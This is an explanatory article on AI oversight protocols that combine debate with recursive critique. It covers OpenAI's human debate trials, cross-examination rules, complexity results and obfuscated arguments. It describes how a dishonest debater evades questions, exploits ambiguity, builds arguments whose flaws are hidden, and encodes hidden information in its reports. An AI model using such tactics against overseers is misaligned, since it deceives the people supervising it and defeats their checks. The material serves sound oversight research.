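# Oversight protocols that combine AI debate with recursive critique

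## What are AI debate and recursive critique, and why combine them?

AI debate and recursive critique are two ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too long for a person to check. In AI debate, two models argue against each other, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. In recursive critique, a model criticises an answer, another model criticises that criticism, and so on until the judge can assess what is left. Both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Several newer protocols use elements of both.

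*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two uses for such a protocol. It can supply the reward during training, so that the model does best by being honest, or it can catch false answers once the model is in use. Most of the theory concerns training.

### The oversight problem

Developers train models largely by reward. A person or program scores what the model produces, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can do the scoring when a maths problem has a numerical answer or when code comes with tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) counts such automatic checks among the main causes of recent progress in AI, but most work has none. It gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics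 on different subgroups and write up the most surprising one, and even an expert who read the agent's paper could easily miss this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, yet no developer can pay an expert to read a whole contract for one training score.

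A judge who cannot check the work has to rely on how it looks. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model might then learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) turned this situation into a standard comparison condition called consultancy. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time. The judge can ask questions, but no opponent replies. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs supply the reward. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has much the same structure, since one person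 decides whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because its judge hears the case for the right answer only half the time, while a debate judge always hears it. This gives debate an advantage unrelated to the quality of its rules.

### Debate as proposed in 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave the original rules for AI debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, and both train by playing against copies of themselves, as Go-playing systems do. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

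Under these rules, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater needs to show only one flaw in the opponent's case, however many arguments the opponent has offered. Irving and colleagues claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The whole proposal depends on this claim, which they call an empirical matter.

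The theoretical support for debate and recursive critique comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In this analysis, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can settle only the problems in the class P. If one model may give the judge a solution to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If a second model may object to the solution, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a solution to which every objection fails?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question and moves debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the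 question's length and both sides play perfectly, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. It also includes counting the primes below a very large number, which Irving and colleagues use to show how little the judge has to do. Suppose the number has 200 binary digits. Alice, the first debater, states how many primes lie below it and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob again says which count is wrong, and after about 200 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract a few counts and test one number for primality.

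To know which half contains the lie in this game, Bob must know the true counts, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need on the order of 2 to the power 100 steps to find them. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, but Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption too strong, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI, however superhuman, is unlikely to solve the worst cases of even NP-hard problems, let alone those of PSPACE. Limited computation also means that the honest debater may be unable to find the lie. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither debater can locate. The 2018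 theorem therefore shows that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck, but not that honesty wins between real models.

### Recursive critique

The idea of critiquing critiques dates back to the original AI debate proposal, in which Irving and colleagues observed that a flaw in an answer may be too hard for a person to judge, that an alleged flaw can have flaws of its own, and so on. They saw debate as the natural limit of this series. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a more cooperative approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In recursive reward modeling, people first train a simple assistant, then use it to help them evaluate a more capable model, which in turn helps them evaluate the next. An assistant for judging a novel might summarise the plot and check the grammar. Saunders and colleagues used critiques as the assistance and proposed training "critiquers of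 critiquers" as a later step.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) define the chain formally in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. It starts with two responses to a question, each with its full reasoning. A first-level critique takes the question and both responses, and returns an assessment and its own answer. A second-level critique takes the same material plus a pair of first-level critiques, and also returns an assessment and an answer. Higher levels repeat the pattern. By their count, a first-level critique takes about as much work as three plain responses, because it includes the work of writing the two responses beneath it. The second and third levels take about as much as five and seven.

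Researchers hope that each level is easier to judge than the one below. A reader may be unable to check a long mathematical proof, but a critique of the proof has already picked out the steps that matter, and checking the critique may take much less skill. Wen and colleagues compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments and leaves the details to them. They hypothesize that judging gets easier at each level but don't prove it.

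Recursive critique differs from debate mainly in its payoffs. Debate is zero-sum, so exactly one side wins even when both have given the same answer. In recursive critique, critics may agree with the answer and with each other, and the judge may accept their consensus, or reject both sides and reach an independent verdict.

### One code change, judged both ways

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate debate with a large pull request, a bundle of code changes that a programmer submits for review. One model acts as the author and the other as the reviewer. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the change relies on), claiming that the library does not behave as the author says. The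 author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version than the one documented. The judge can quickly look up the version without reading or understanding the pull request.

Recursive critique could lead the judge to the same check. Two critics read the change independently. One reports that the function returns a wrong value, while the other finds it correct and mentions the documentation. A third model compares the two critiques and reports that they differ only over the library call and that the documentation belongs to another version. The judge again looks up the version.

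Now suppose the versions do differ, but the library call works the same way in both. The reviewer's last statement is true, and the author's code is correct. In the debate, the outcome depends on whether the author has a turn left to explain this. If not, the judge may well give the win to the reviewer, and training will then penalize correct code. The judge of the critiques can accept the correction about the version and still approve the change.

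Suppose instead that the version difference is a real bug. In the debate, the reviewer has a strong incentive to look for it, because a reviewer who finds nothing loses. In the chain of critiques, the third model may stop after concluding that the documentation supports the second critic, and no opponent gains by proving it wrong. The judge is free to reject both sides, but that helps little if nobody has mentioned the bug.

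### Why combine them

Recursive critique lacks an incentive to search, so it does not guarantee that the truth comes out. Saunders and colleagues noted that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes would grow into larger mistakes in the model it helps to train. Debate provides the incentive and, under idealised assumptions, the guarantee. But its verdict is crude, because one side always loses and the judge sees only a single line of argument, while the right answer may depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together.

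In theory, the two methods can handle equally hard problems. Saunders and colleagues place n-step debate and n-step recursive reward modeling at the same level of the polynomial hierarchy. The methods differ in what the judge decides. In the simplest debate, one model answers, another writes a critique, and the answer counts as good exactly when the judge finds the critique unhelpful. In assisted judging, the person may read several critiques and then judge the answer itself. A hybrid can draw on both, for example by rewarding a critic for finding flaws while letting someone else challenge the critic. Developers already have reason to care about such designs, since Li and colleagues report that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has used one model to critique proofs and another to critique the critiques.

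### Argument trees and five properties

Most of these designs operate on an argument tree. The claim in dispute is at the top, supported by subclaims that may rest on subclaims of their own, down to statements that the judge can check directly, called leaves. If every claim has q subclaims and the tree has d levels of subclaims, it has q to the power d leaves, so ten subclaims per claim and four levels give 10,000 leaves. A rule agreed in advance determines the answer to each claim from the answers to its subclaims. It might require all of them to be true, or only a majority.

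Debate avoids the need to read the whole argument tree by making one subclaim or objection the subject of the next round. A computation of about a million steps, for example, can be halved repeatedly until a single step is left after 20 rounds. Beth Barnes, who ran early trials of debate rules with human players, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that if a debater is looking for a flawed leaf and ends at a sound one, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound, but only if the debater was searching competently. She also distinguished the argument tree from the game tree, which contains every reply the debaters could make at each point.

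The designs can be compared on five properties. The first two are completeness, which means that an honest debater with a correct answer can win, and soundness, which means that an honest opponent can beat a debater with a wrong answer. In the 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice asserts an answer and Bob disputes it. Completeness requires that when Alice is right and plays honestly, the judge accepts her answer with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that when she is wrong and Bob plays honestly, the judge accepts with probability at most s, whatever Alice does. Because c must be above one half and s below it, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them. A protocol needs both properties, since a judge who rejected every answer would have perfect soundness but would never accept a correct answer.

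The third factor is how much computation the honest debater needs, either in absolute terms or compared with its opponent. A guarantee is of little help in training if only a debater with unlimited computation can use it.

The fourth property is the kind of equilibrium that training has to find. Honesty is a dominant strategy if it is best whatever the opponent does. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a weaker condition, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other gives the best reply to it. For soundness, this means that every dishonest strategy can be beaten by some reply, but the reply may be different for each strategy and complicated to find. Li and colleagues argue that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable in practice.

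The last property is judge effort, which is measured in different ways. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the judge's queries to the transcript and proves that, for any problem debate can decide, this number need grow only with the logarithm of the size of the question. Other measures are the amount of text the judge reads, the minutes spent, or the number of debates judged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) count the questions put to human judgement. The debaters also need to know what people would say, but they can predict it from what they have already learned, so only the judge's questions take human time.

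## How do objections, rebuttals and cross-examination work within one debate?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues left the format of a debate largely unspecified. In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the models and found that a dishonest debater could often avoid being caught. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the failures they saw and the stricter rules they developed in response.

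In each trial, one debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. Both understood the subject much better than the judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful use of concepts but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team looked for questions that the debaters understood well but attentive judges often got wrong. A question about slinkies, the toy springs, was a problem because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation.

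### What went wrong in free-text debates

The early debates consisted of free statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing, or had seen only one explanation that might be right or wrong. The crowdworkers hurried through the task, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters. These judges spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable.

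Much of the trouble came from debaters evading questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. After a few exchanges like this, the judge could no longer tell which points still needed an answer. The debaters often ended up rewording the most compelling part of their case, and the argument never narrowed down to the flaw.

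A sharper judge might not have helped. Barnes told Filan that when two physicists argue about a problem you don't understand, and each says the other has made a mistake, you can't know which mistake to pursue. The debaters do know, so the rules should let them decide what to debate next.

The dishonest side also did well when it set the terms of the discussion. It could break the problem down in a misleading way and then fill in the steps with individually true statements. An honest debater who could only attack this case seemed to do worse than one who presented their own. Barnes and colleagues therefore had both sides write at the same time, each building an argument and attacking the other's.

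### The rules for a round

Each round is about a claim and an objection to it, with one debater on each side. It has four steps:

1. Both debaters support their position with two to four subclaims. The position and its subclaims together may take up at most 250 characters.
2. Both debaters object to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection is a critique of one subclaim or of the way the subclaims fit together.
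3. The criticised debater concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument. By challenging one, the debater accepts that the whole debate may turn on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debater who raised it defends it, and the other defends the original subclaim.

The debate ends when no challenged objection is left or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The judge then decides only the last round, using the earlier ones for context. To do this, the judge considers whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

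Under these rules, a debater can no longer ignore an objection. Conceding it weakens the debater's argument, and challenging it can make it the debate's only topic. The criticised side gives its rebuttal in the next round by defending the subclaim, and the judge reads this defence next to the objection. Each debater writes at most 500 characters per round, so the judge reads about 1,000 characters for each level of the argument tree. With five levels and four subclaims per claim, the tree has 1,024 leaves, but the judge reads only about 5,000 characters.

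Someone has to pick which challenged objection the next round covers. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick, to be conservative. If the honest debater wins even then, they should also win under a fairer rule.

The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge can then treat anything both sides accept as true, and can look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two whole cases against each other. The assumption is often false, since both models may lie during training. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy more than half of the time, whatever the judge does when both sides lie. They were less sure about training, where a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give a model no credit for lying a little less than before.

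Concessions were harder to interpret. When a debate ended early, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted each conceded objection if the debaters had argued it out. The researchers were fairly sure that this assumption was wrong. Suppose an honest debater expects to win 90% of the time after conceding a weak objection, but only 85% of the time after staking the debate on it. The debater should concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding.

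### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a small version of the prime-counting game. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

To support a total of nine, the dishonest debater splits the range and gives a count for each half. Its count of four primes between 10 and 20 is correct, so it has to claim that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four. The dishonest debater challenges this objection, which becomes the subject of the next round.

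The dishonest debater now has to split the lower half, and claims that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, for a total of five. The second count looks plausible because "between" is ambiguous. The range contains two primes, 5 and 7, if it includes 5, but only 7 if it starts after 5. Before objecting, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. With that definition, the subclaim is false, so the honest debater objects that the range contains only one prime. The last round is about that objection, and the judge can settle it by checking the numbers from 6 to 10.

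If the dishonest debater had instead answered that the range includes 5, the subclaim would have been true, but the two ranges would have overlapped and 5 would have been counted twice. The honest debater would then have objected that the subclaims do not add up to five primes. The dishonest debater loses with either answer, as long as it has to pick one before knowing which objection the honest debater will raise.

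### Rules against misleading implications, loops and overconfidence

By December 2020 the team had run into more failures and added more rules. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* pairs each rule with the problem it was meant to solve.

At first, the debaters argued over whether a claim was true. This caused problems because some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. "The king of France is bald" is one example, since France has no king, and many ordinary claims raise similar difficulties. The format was therefore changed so that each round posed a question, both sides answered it, and the judge picked the better answer. The debaters supported their answers with smaller questions and answers, which served as subclaims.

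A dishonest debater can also mislead with subclaims that are all true but together suggest something false. An honest debater who has to attack one subclaim then has no false one to choose. The new rules added a question to every round about which answer to the main question is better, given all the answers in that round. The honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round and explain why the implication is wrong.

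Debates could also loop endlessly. If a randomly chosen debater picks the next topic, a dishonest debater can return to the same question every time they are chosen, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can assess. Barnes told Filan that forced draws worried the team as much as dishonest wins, because a protocol whose debates always end in draws is useless.

The solution was to have both debaters state, at the end of each round, whether they will give up a small part of their score to pick the next topic. If neither will, the debate ends. If one will, that debater picks, and if both will, a random draw decides between them. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice deducts two. An honest debater who needs ten choices to reach a plain error loses 20 points but recovers them by winning. A dishonest debater who gives up 20 points searching a sound argument for errors finds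 none and recovers nothing. This works only if the honest debater knows where the error is, because otherwise the honest debater also gives up points without result.

Probabilities needed a different kind of scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the opponent says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the actual outcome, the opponent wins 98% of the time, so training teaches models to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano used a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Their rule measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's.

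With natural logarithms, the opponent gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, the opponent loses about 0.09 points per claim by exaggerating. The team therefore proposed training debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

The last of these rules covers answers that depend on each other. The dishonest debater might argue that the honest answer must be wrong if claims A and B are both true. The honest debater may have good reason to believe that one of them is false without knowing which. If the honest debater gave each a 50% chance, that would suggest that both might well be true. The rule therefore requires each debater to take the earlier answers as given, so the honest debater can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true.

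### Ambiguity and the melting iceberg

Narrowing a debate to a single step gives the dishonest debater a new opportunity, because a short statement out of context can have several meanings. Barnes and colleagues found this in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows.

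A floating object displaces its own weight in water. Letting the air out hardly changes the weight, so the iceberg as a whole displaces as much water as before, and nothing spills. The ice alone takes up more room below the waterline, because it moves down into space the air pocket used to fill.

The false argument depends on mixing these two facts. Its first step is that the displacement of the iceberg increases, and its second is that the water therefore spills over. If the honest debater attacks the first step, the opponent says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, whose displacement does increase. If the honest debater attacks the second step, the opponent says that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, and an increase in their displacement would make the water spill over. Each step is defensible on its own, but no single meaning supports both. Philosophers call this move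 the motte-and-bailey fallacy.

The honest debater can try to explain the ambiguity to the judge, but this takes a long sentence about how the opponent used a phrase two rounds ago. The debater has only 250 characters, and the judge already finds displacement confusing. Barnes and colleagues report that such explanations didn't work reliably. Other words in the same argument were ambiguous too. "Displacement" could refer to air as well as water, and "weight" could mean either the force of gravity or the slightly smaller downward force that remains after buoyancy in air. The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters also write short, imprecise sentences.

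Asking the opponent for clarification doesn't solve the problem either, because by then the opponent knows which step is being challenged and can choose whichever meaning suits its case.

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes first wanted debaters to commit to all their claims in advance. Barnes told Filan that this was hopeless, since nobody can write down everything they might need to say against an opponent who is looking for gaps. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested the solution of putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened next.

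For cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a model whenever the model makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy a question, and the copy answers without knowing how the debate continued. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and quote one of the answers to the judge instead of making its own argument. In effect, a statement means whatever the model would have said it meant right after making it.

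In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the second step, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean more water is displaced in total. If it usually answers "both", the honest debater attacks the first step, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. The copy can't pick the convenient answer because it has no information about which step is in dispute.

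The copy could answer at random, but asking the same question repeatedly can expose this. If the copy gives each answer half of the time, the chance that ten answers all agree is one in 512. If it gives one answer 90% of the time, ten questions still produce a contradiction about 65% of the time. The dishonest debater must therefore either commit to one meaning and leave the flaw exposed, or keep both and risk contradicting itself. An honest debater who makes occasional mistakes faces the same risk, since the opponent may ask ten times and quote the worst answer, so the judge has to decide whether an inconsistency is accidental or deliberate.

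Cross-examination adds little to the judge's effort because it takes place outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater quotes. It also lets the debaters find out early which claims they agree on, so they can argue about the rest.

### Why the theoretical reach grows from PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate decide harder problems. Without it, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because the judge can read only a transcript of polynomial length. A computer can find the best play in such a game by trying every continuation in turn, using only about as much memory as the transcript itself. With cross-examination, debate reaches NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

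Barnes and colleagues show where the extra power comes from by considering a computation that runs for 2^n steps and uses more memory than the judge could ever read. The dishonest debater claims a false result. If the memory were small, the debaters could keep halving the computation until a single step remained, as in the prime-counting game. But with a memory this large, the dishonest debater can only describe each state vaguely. After two moves, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many versions of the middle state may fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many others may fit some version of the end, even if none fits both, so the honest debater can't find out which half is wrong with any manageable number of questions.

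Suppose the honest debater can question a copy of the dishonest debater saved at the start. It can ask for any single bit of the memory at any step, and the copy isn't told which half is in dispute. If the copy would always give the same answer to the same question, its answers amount to a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes the record down. Because the final result is false, this record must contain a wrong step. The honest debater knows what the copy would answer, so it can steer the debate to that step in n rounds, and the judge compares the few bits that the step involves. If the dishonest debater then gives different values for those bits, the honest debater quotes the copy. The record can also include guesses, such as a proposed solution to an enormous puzzle, which is why the class is NEXP and not just the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

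Police use the same principle when they question two suspects in separate rooms. In the theory of interactive proofs, too, a verifier can check problems in PSPACE with one prover, but problems in NEXP with several provers who cannot communicate. Later papers also use "cross-examination" for a shorter procedure in which one debater writes out a computation and the other points to a single step for the judge to check, as in the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

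The NEXP argument relies on strong assumptions about the debaters. The honest debater has to know what the copy would answer, or at least how often it would give each answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by having a single model play both sides. That alone isn't enough, because each debater might focus on its own case and never work out how the other would defend a detail. Barnes told Filan that the two debaters would therefore share activations, the intermediate values a neural network computes as it processes text, so that each could draw on what the other had worked out.

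The proof also assumes unlimited computing power, as the PSPACE theorem does. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) defines a protocol as "accessing" a class of problems if a judge with limited computation can follow a strategy under which an optimal model always answers those problems correctly. The judge need not be able to verify the answers. One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on problems this hard, so arguments about optimal play cannot establish that real models are safe. Another replied that knowing what would happen under optimal play is still useful, just as engineers trust a learning method more if it provably converges under ideal conditions.

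Both have a point, but the objection matters more here because the proof depends on the honest debater finding one wrong step in an exponentially long record. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust essentially only conclusions that this debater could have verified itself. Cross-examination removes an advantage that the dishonest side gets from vagueness, whether the debaters are weak or strong, but extending debate to NEXP requires debaters that nobody will ever train.

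### How human debaters approximated copies

Human debaters can't be saved as copies, so Barnes and colleagues looked for rules that would give them similar incentives. In the first version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question can send the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent settles on an answer there, and they replay the debate from that point. Once they reach the end without going back, each has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, which is equivalent to fixing the answers in advance. The method relies on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back. In the worst case, the debate would take exponentially long.

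The second version uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If a debater suspects that the opponent has adapted an answer to suit the situation, the opponent's partner returns, reads the debate and notes up to the original statement, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the returning partner. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate.

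The researchers had not tested this version when they described it, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose should challenge immediately, whether or not the opponent has changed an answer. In the simpler version that Barnes and Christiano describe, the partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the cross-examination questions directly. This gives the debaters good reason to leave clear notes, because a partner who misreads them may contradict the team.

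### How well the rules worked

The team wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and because checking progress towards it was faster than running statistical comparisons with the two baselines.

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they were still working through failures that were easy to find. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for volunteers to help find weaknesses in the rules. The volunteers needed to be good at physics and deception, and would play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes for the last round. Barnes believed that a practised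 honest debater who understood the right answer should win, but the team planned to start with a small pilot.

The December update describes improvements to the trials but gives no success rate. Crowdworkers now had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly before they could judge. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the real questions would still be hard for them. A separate person who didn't see the debate answered questions about what each puzzle meant, so that the debaters wouldn't spend time arguing over the wording. When Filan asked about the work in 2021, Barnes called "experiments" a slightly strong word for it and described people trying to play the game strategically while the team adjusted the rules.

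The evidence for the rules therefore comes mostly from the design process, in which a small group of people found tricks, wrote rules against them and judged that the rules worked. Barnes told Filan that the team thought they had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point. This is useful evidence about human tricks, but it is weak evidence of how often a judge would be right, or of how the rules would work on models that have trained against them for millions of debates.

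### Evasive answers and other weaknesses

Barnes and colleagues expected that if a dishonest strategy could defeat cross-examination, it would probably combine evasion with inconsistency. Cross-examination relies on answers that commit the debater to a position. A copy of the debater that never says anything specific gives the opponent no step to attack and no contradiction to quote. If asked whether it agrees with a claim, it might reply that the question is badly framed and the claim is neither true nor false.

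They answer that evasion hurts the debater who uses it. A debater needs specific claims to make its case, and it shouldn't be able to rely later on a claim the copy declined to endorse, because the opponent can show the judge that refusal. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could rephrase the question to meet the stated concerns and quote the next refusal as a sign of bad faith.

This should stop a debater from dodging a claim and then using it. It is less effective when the evasive debater needs only a draw, or when the judge cannot tell a dodge from a fair correction. Some questions are badly framed, and an honest physicist would say so. Punishing every refusal would penalise honest debaters for being precise, but excusing refusals would bring back the problem the structured rules were meant to solve. Barnes and colleagues hoped the quoted exchange would let judges see the difference,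 but they had no rule that guaranteed it.

Training may also be unstable. To avoid exposure, a dishonest debater must be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, even though all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot agree on one without the other team knowing. The researchers suspected that cross-examination, described as a game, has no equilibrium. If so, training has no stable outcome, and this design would lack one of the five properties by which these designs can be compared.

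Even a debate with the right verdict can have unwanted effects. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study the form of cross-examination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced. In one version, a debater reports a probability at every step of a long computation, and its opponent can stop the debate to have the judge check one. The judge estimates the true value from samples and has to tolerate small errors. A debater can therefore shift its reports slightly up or down to pass on information unrelated to the question, without affecting who wins. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist across several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

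None of these rules helps against an obfuscated argument if the debater making it answers every question plainly and consistently. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this problem.

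## Why can a false argument survive when both debaters know it is false?

An obfuscated argument can get past every rule the OpenAI team had added by the end of 2020. Barnes and Christiano describe it as an argument with so many steps that an unguided search would probably miss the few wrong ones that make it invalid. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

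### A number whose factors nobody can find

A person can know that a number has factors without knowing any of them. If 15 were prime, dividing 2 to the power 14 by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. The Miller-Rabin test, a refinement of this idea, works quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits, while finding the factors of such numbers is far harder.

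Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers, to illustrate the problem. The honest debater says that the number is composite, and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. It picks some number X and offers two subclaims, that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. At least one subclaim must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which.

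In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 version, the dishonest debater splits the whole range into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. When the opponent disputes an interval, the debater splits it again. An opponent who could always pick an interval containing a factor would have factored the number by the end of the debate.

The example only works if factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, calls the question one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory. In November 2026, rumours circulated that an AI company had found a fast way to factor. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November. Five days later, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explained that the AI discovery he had heard about concerned lattices, a different basis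 for encryption, and that the attack would need a quantum computer. He had also heard rumours of more immediate dangers, which he could neither trace nor rule out.

Known factoring methods are still far too slow. The steps required by the algorithm in *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (2026) grow as a fixed power of the number being factored, whereas a fast method's would grow only as a fixed power of its digit count. In September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits, but RSA-2048 is still out of reach for conventional computers, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). It is therefore reasonable, as of early December 2026, to call the task intractable.

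A fast factoring method would invalidate the example but wouldn't solve the problem. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the primality proof is much easier than factoring. Failing to find an error in the proof would then be evidence that it is sound, while failing to find a factor would mean very little. They were more worried about arguments that don't look suspicious.

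### The recipe from the physics debates

As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The debater starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if someone accepts it, even though it is false. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way.

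After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that it is allowed to assume, and with enough of them it can defend almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano give an example from formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater defends a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second subclaim is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its condition is false. So exactly one subclaim is false, but the opponent can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

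To defend "A", the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and splits "A" into two subclaims, "if B, then A" and "if B implies A, then A". It splits "if A, then F" in the same way, using a third statement. Exactly one of the four resulting subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, one of them false. An honest debater who doesn't know which one is false should give each statement a 99.9% chance of being true.

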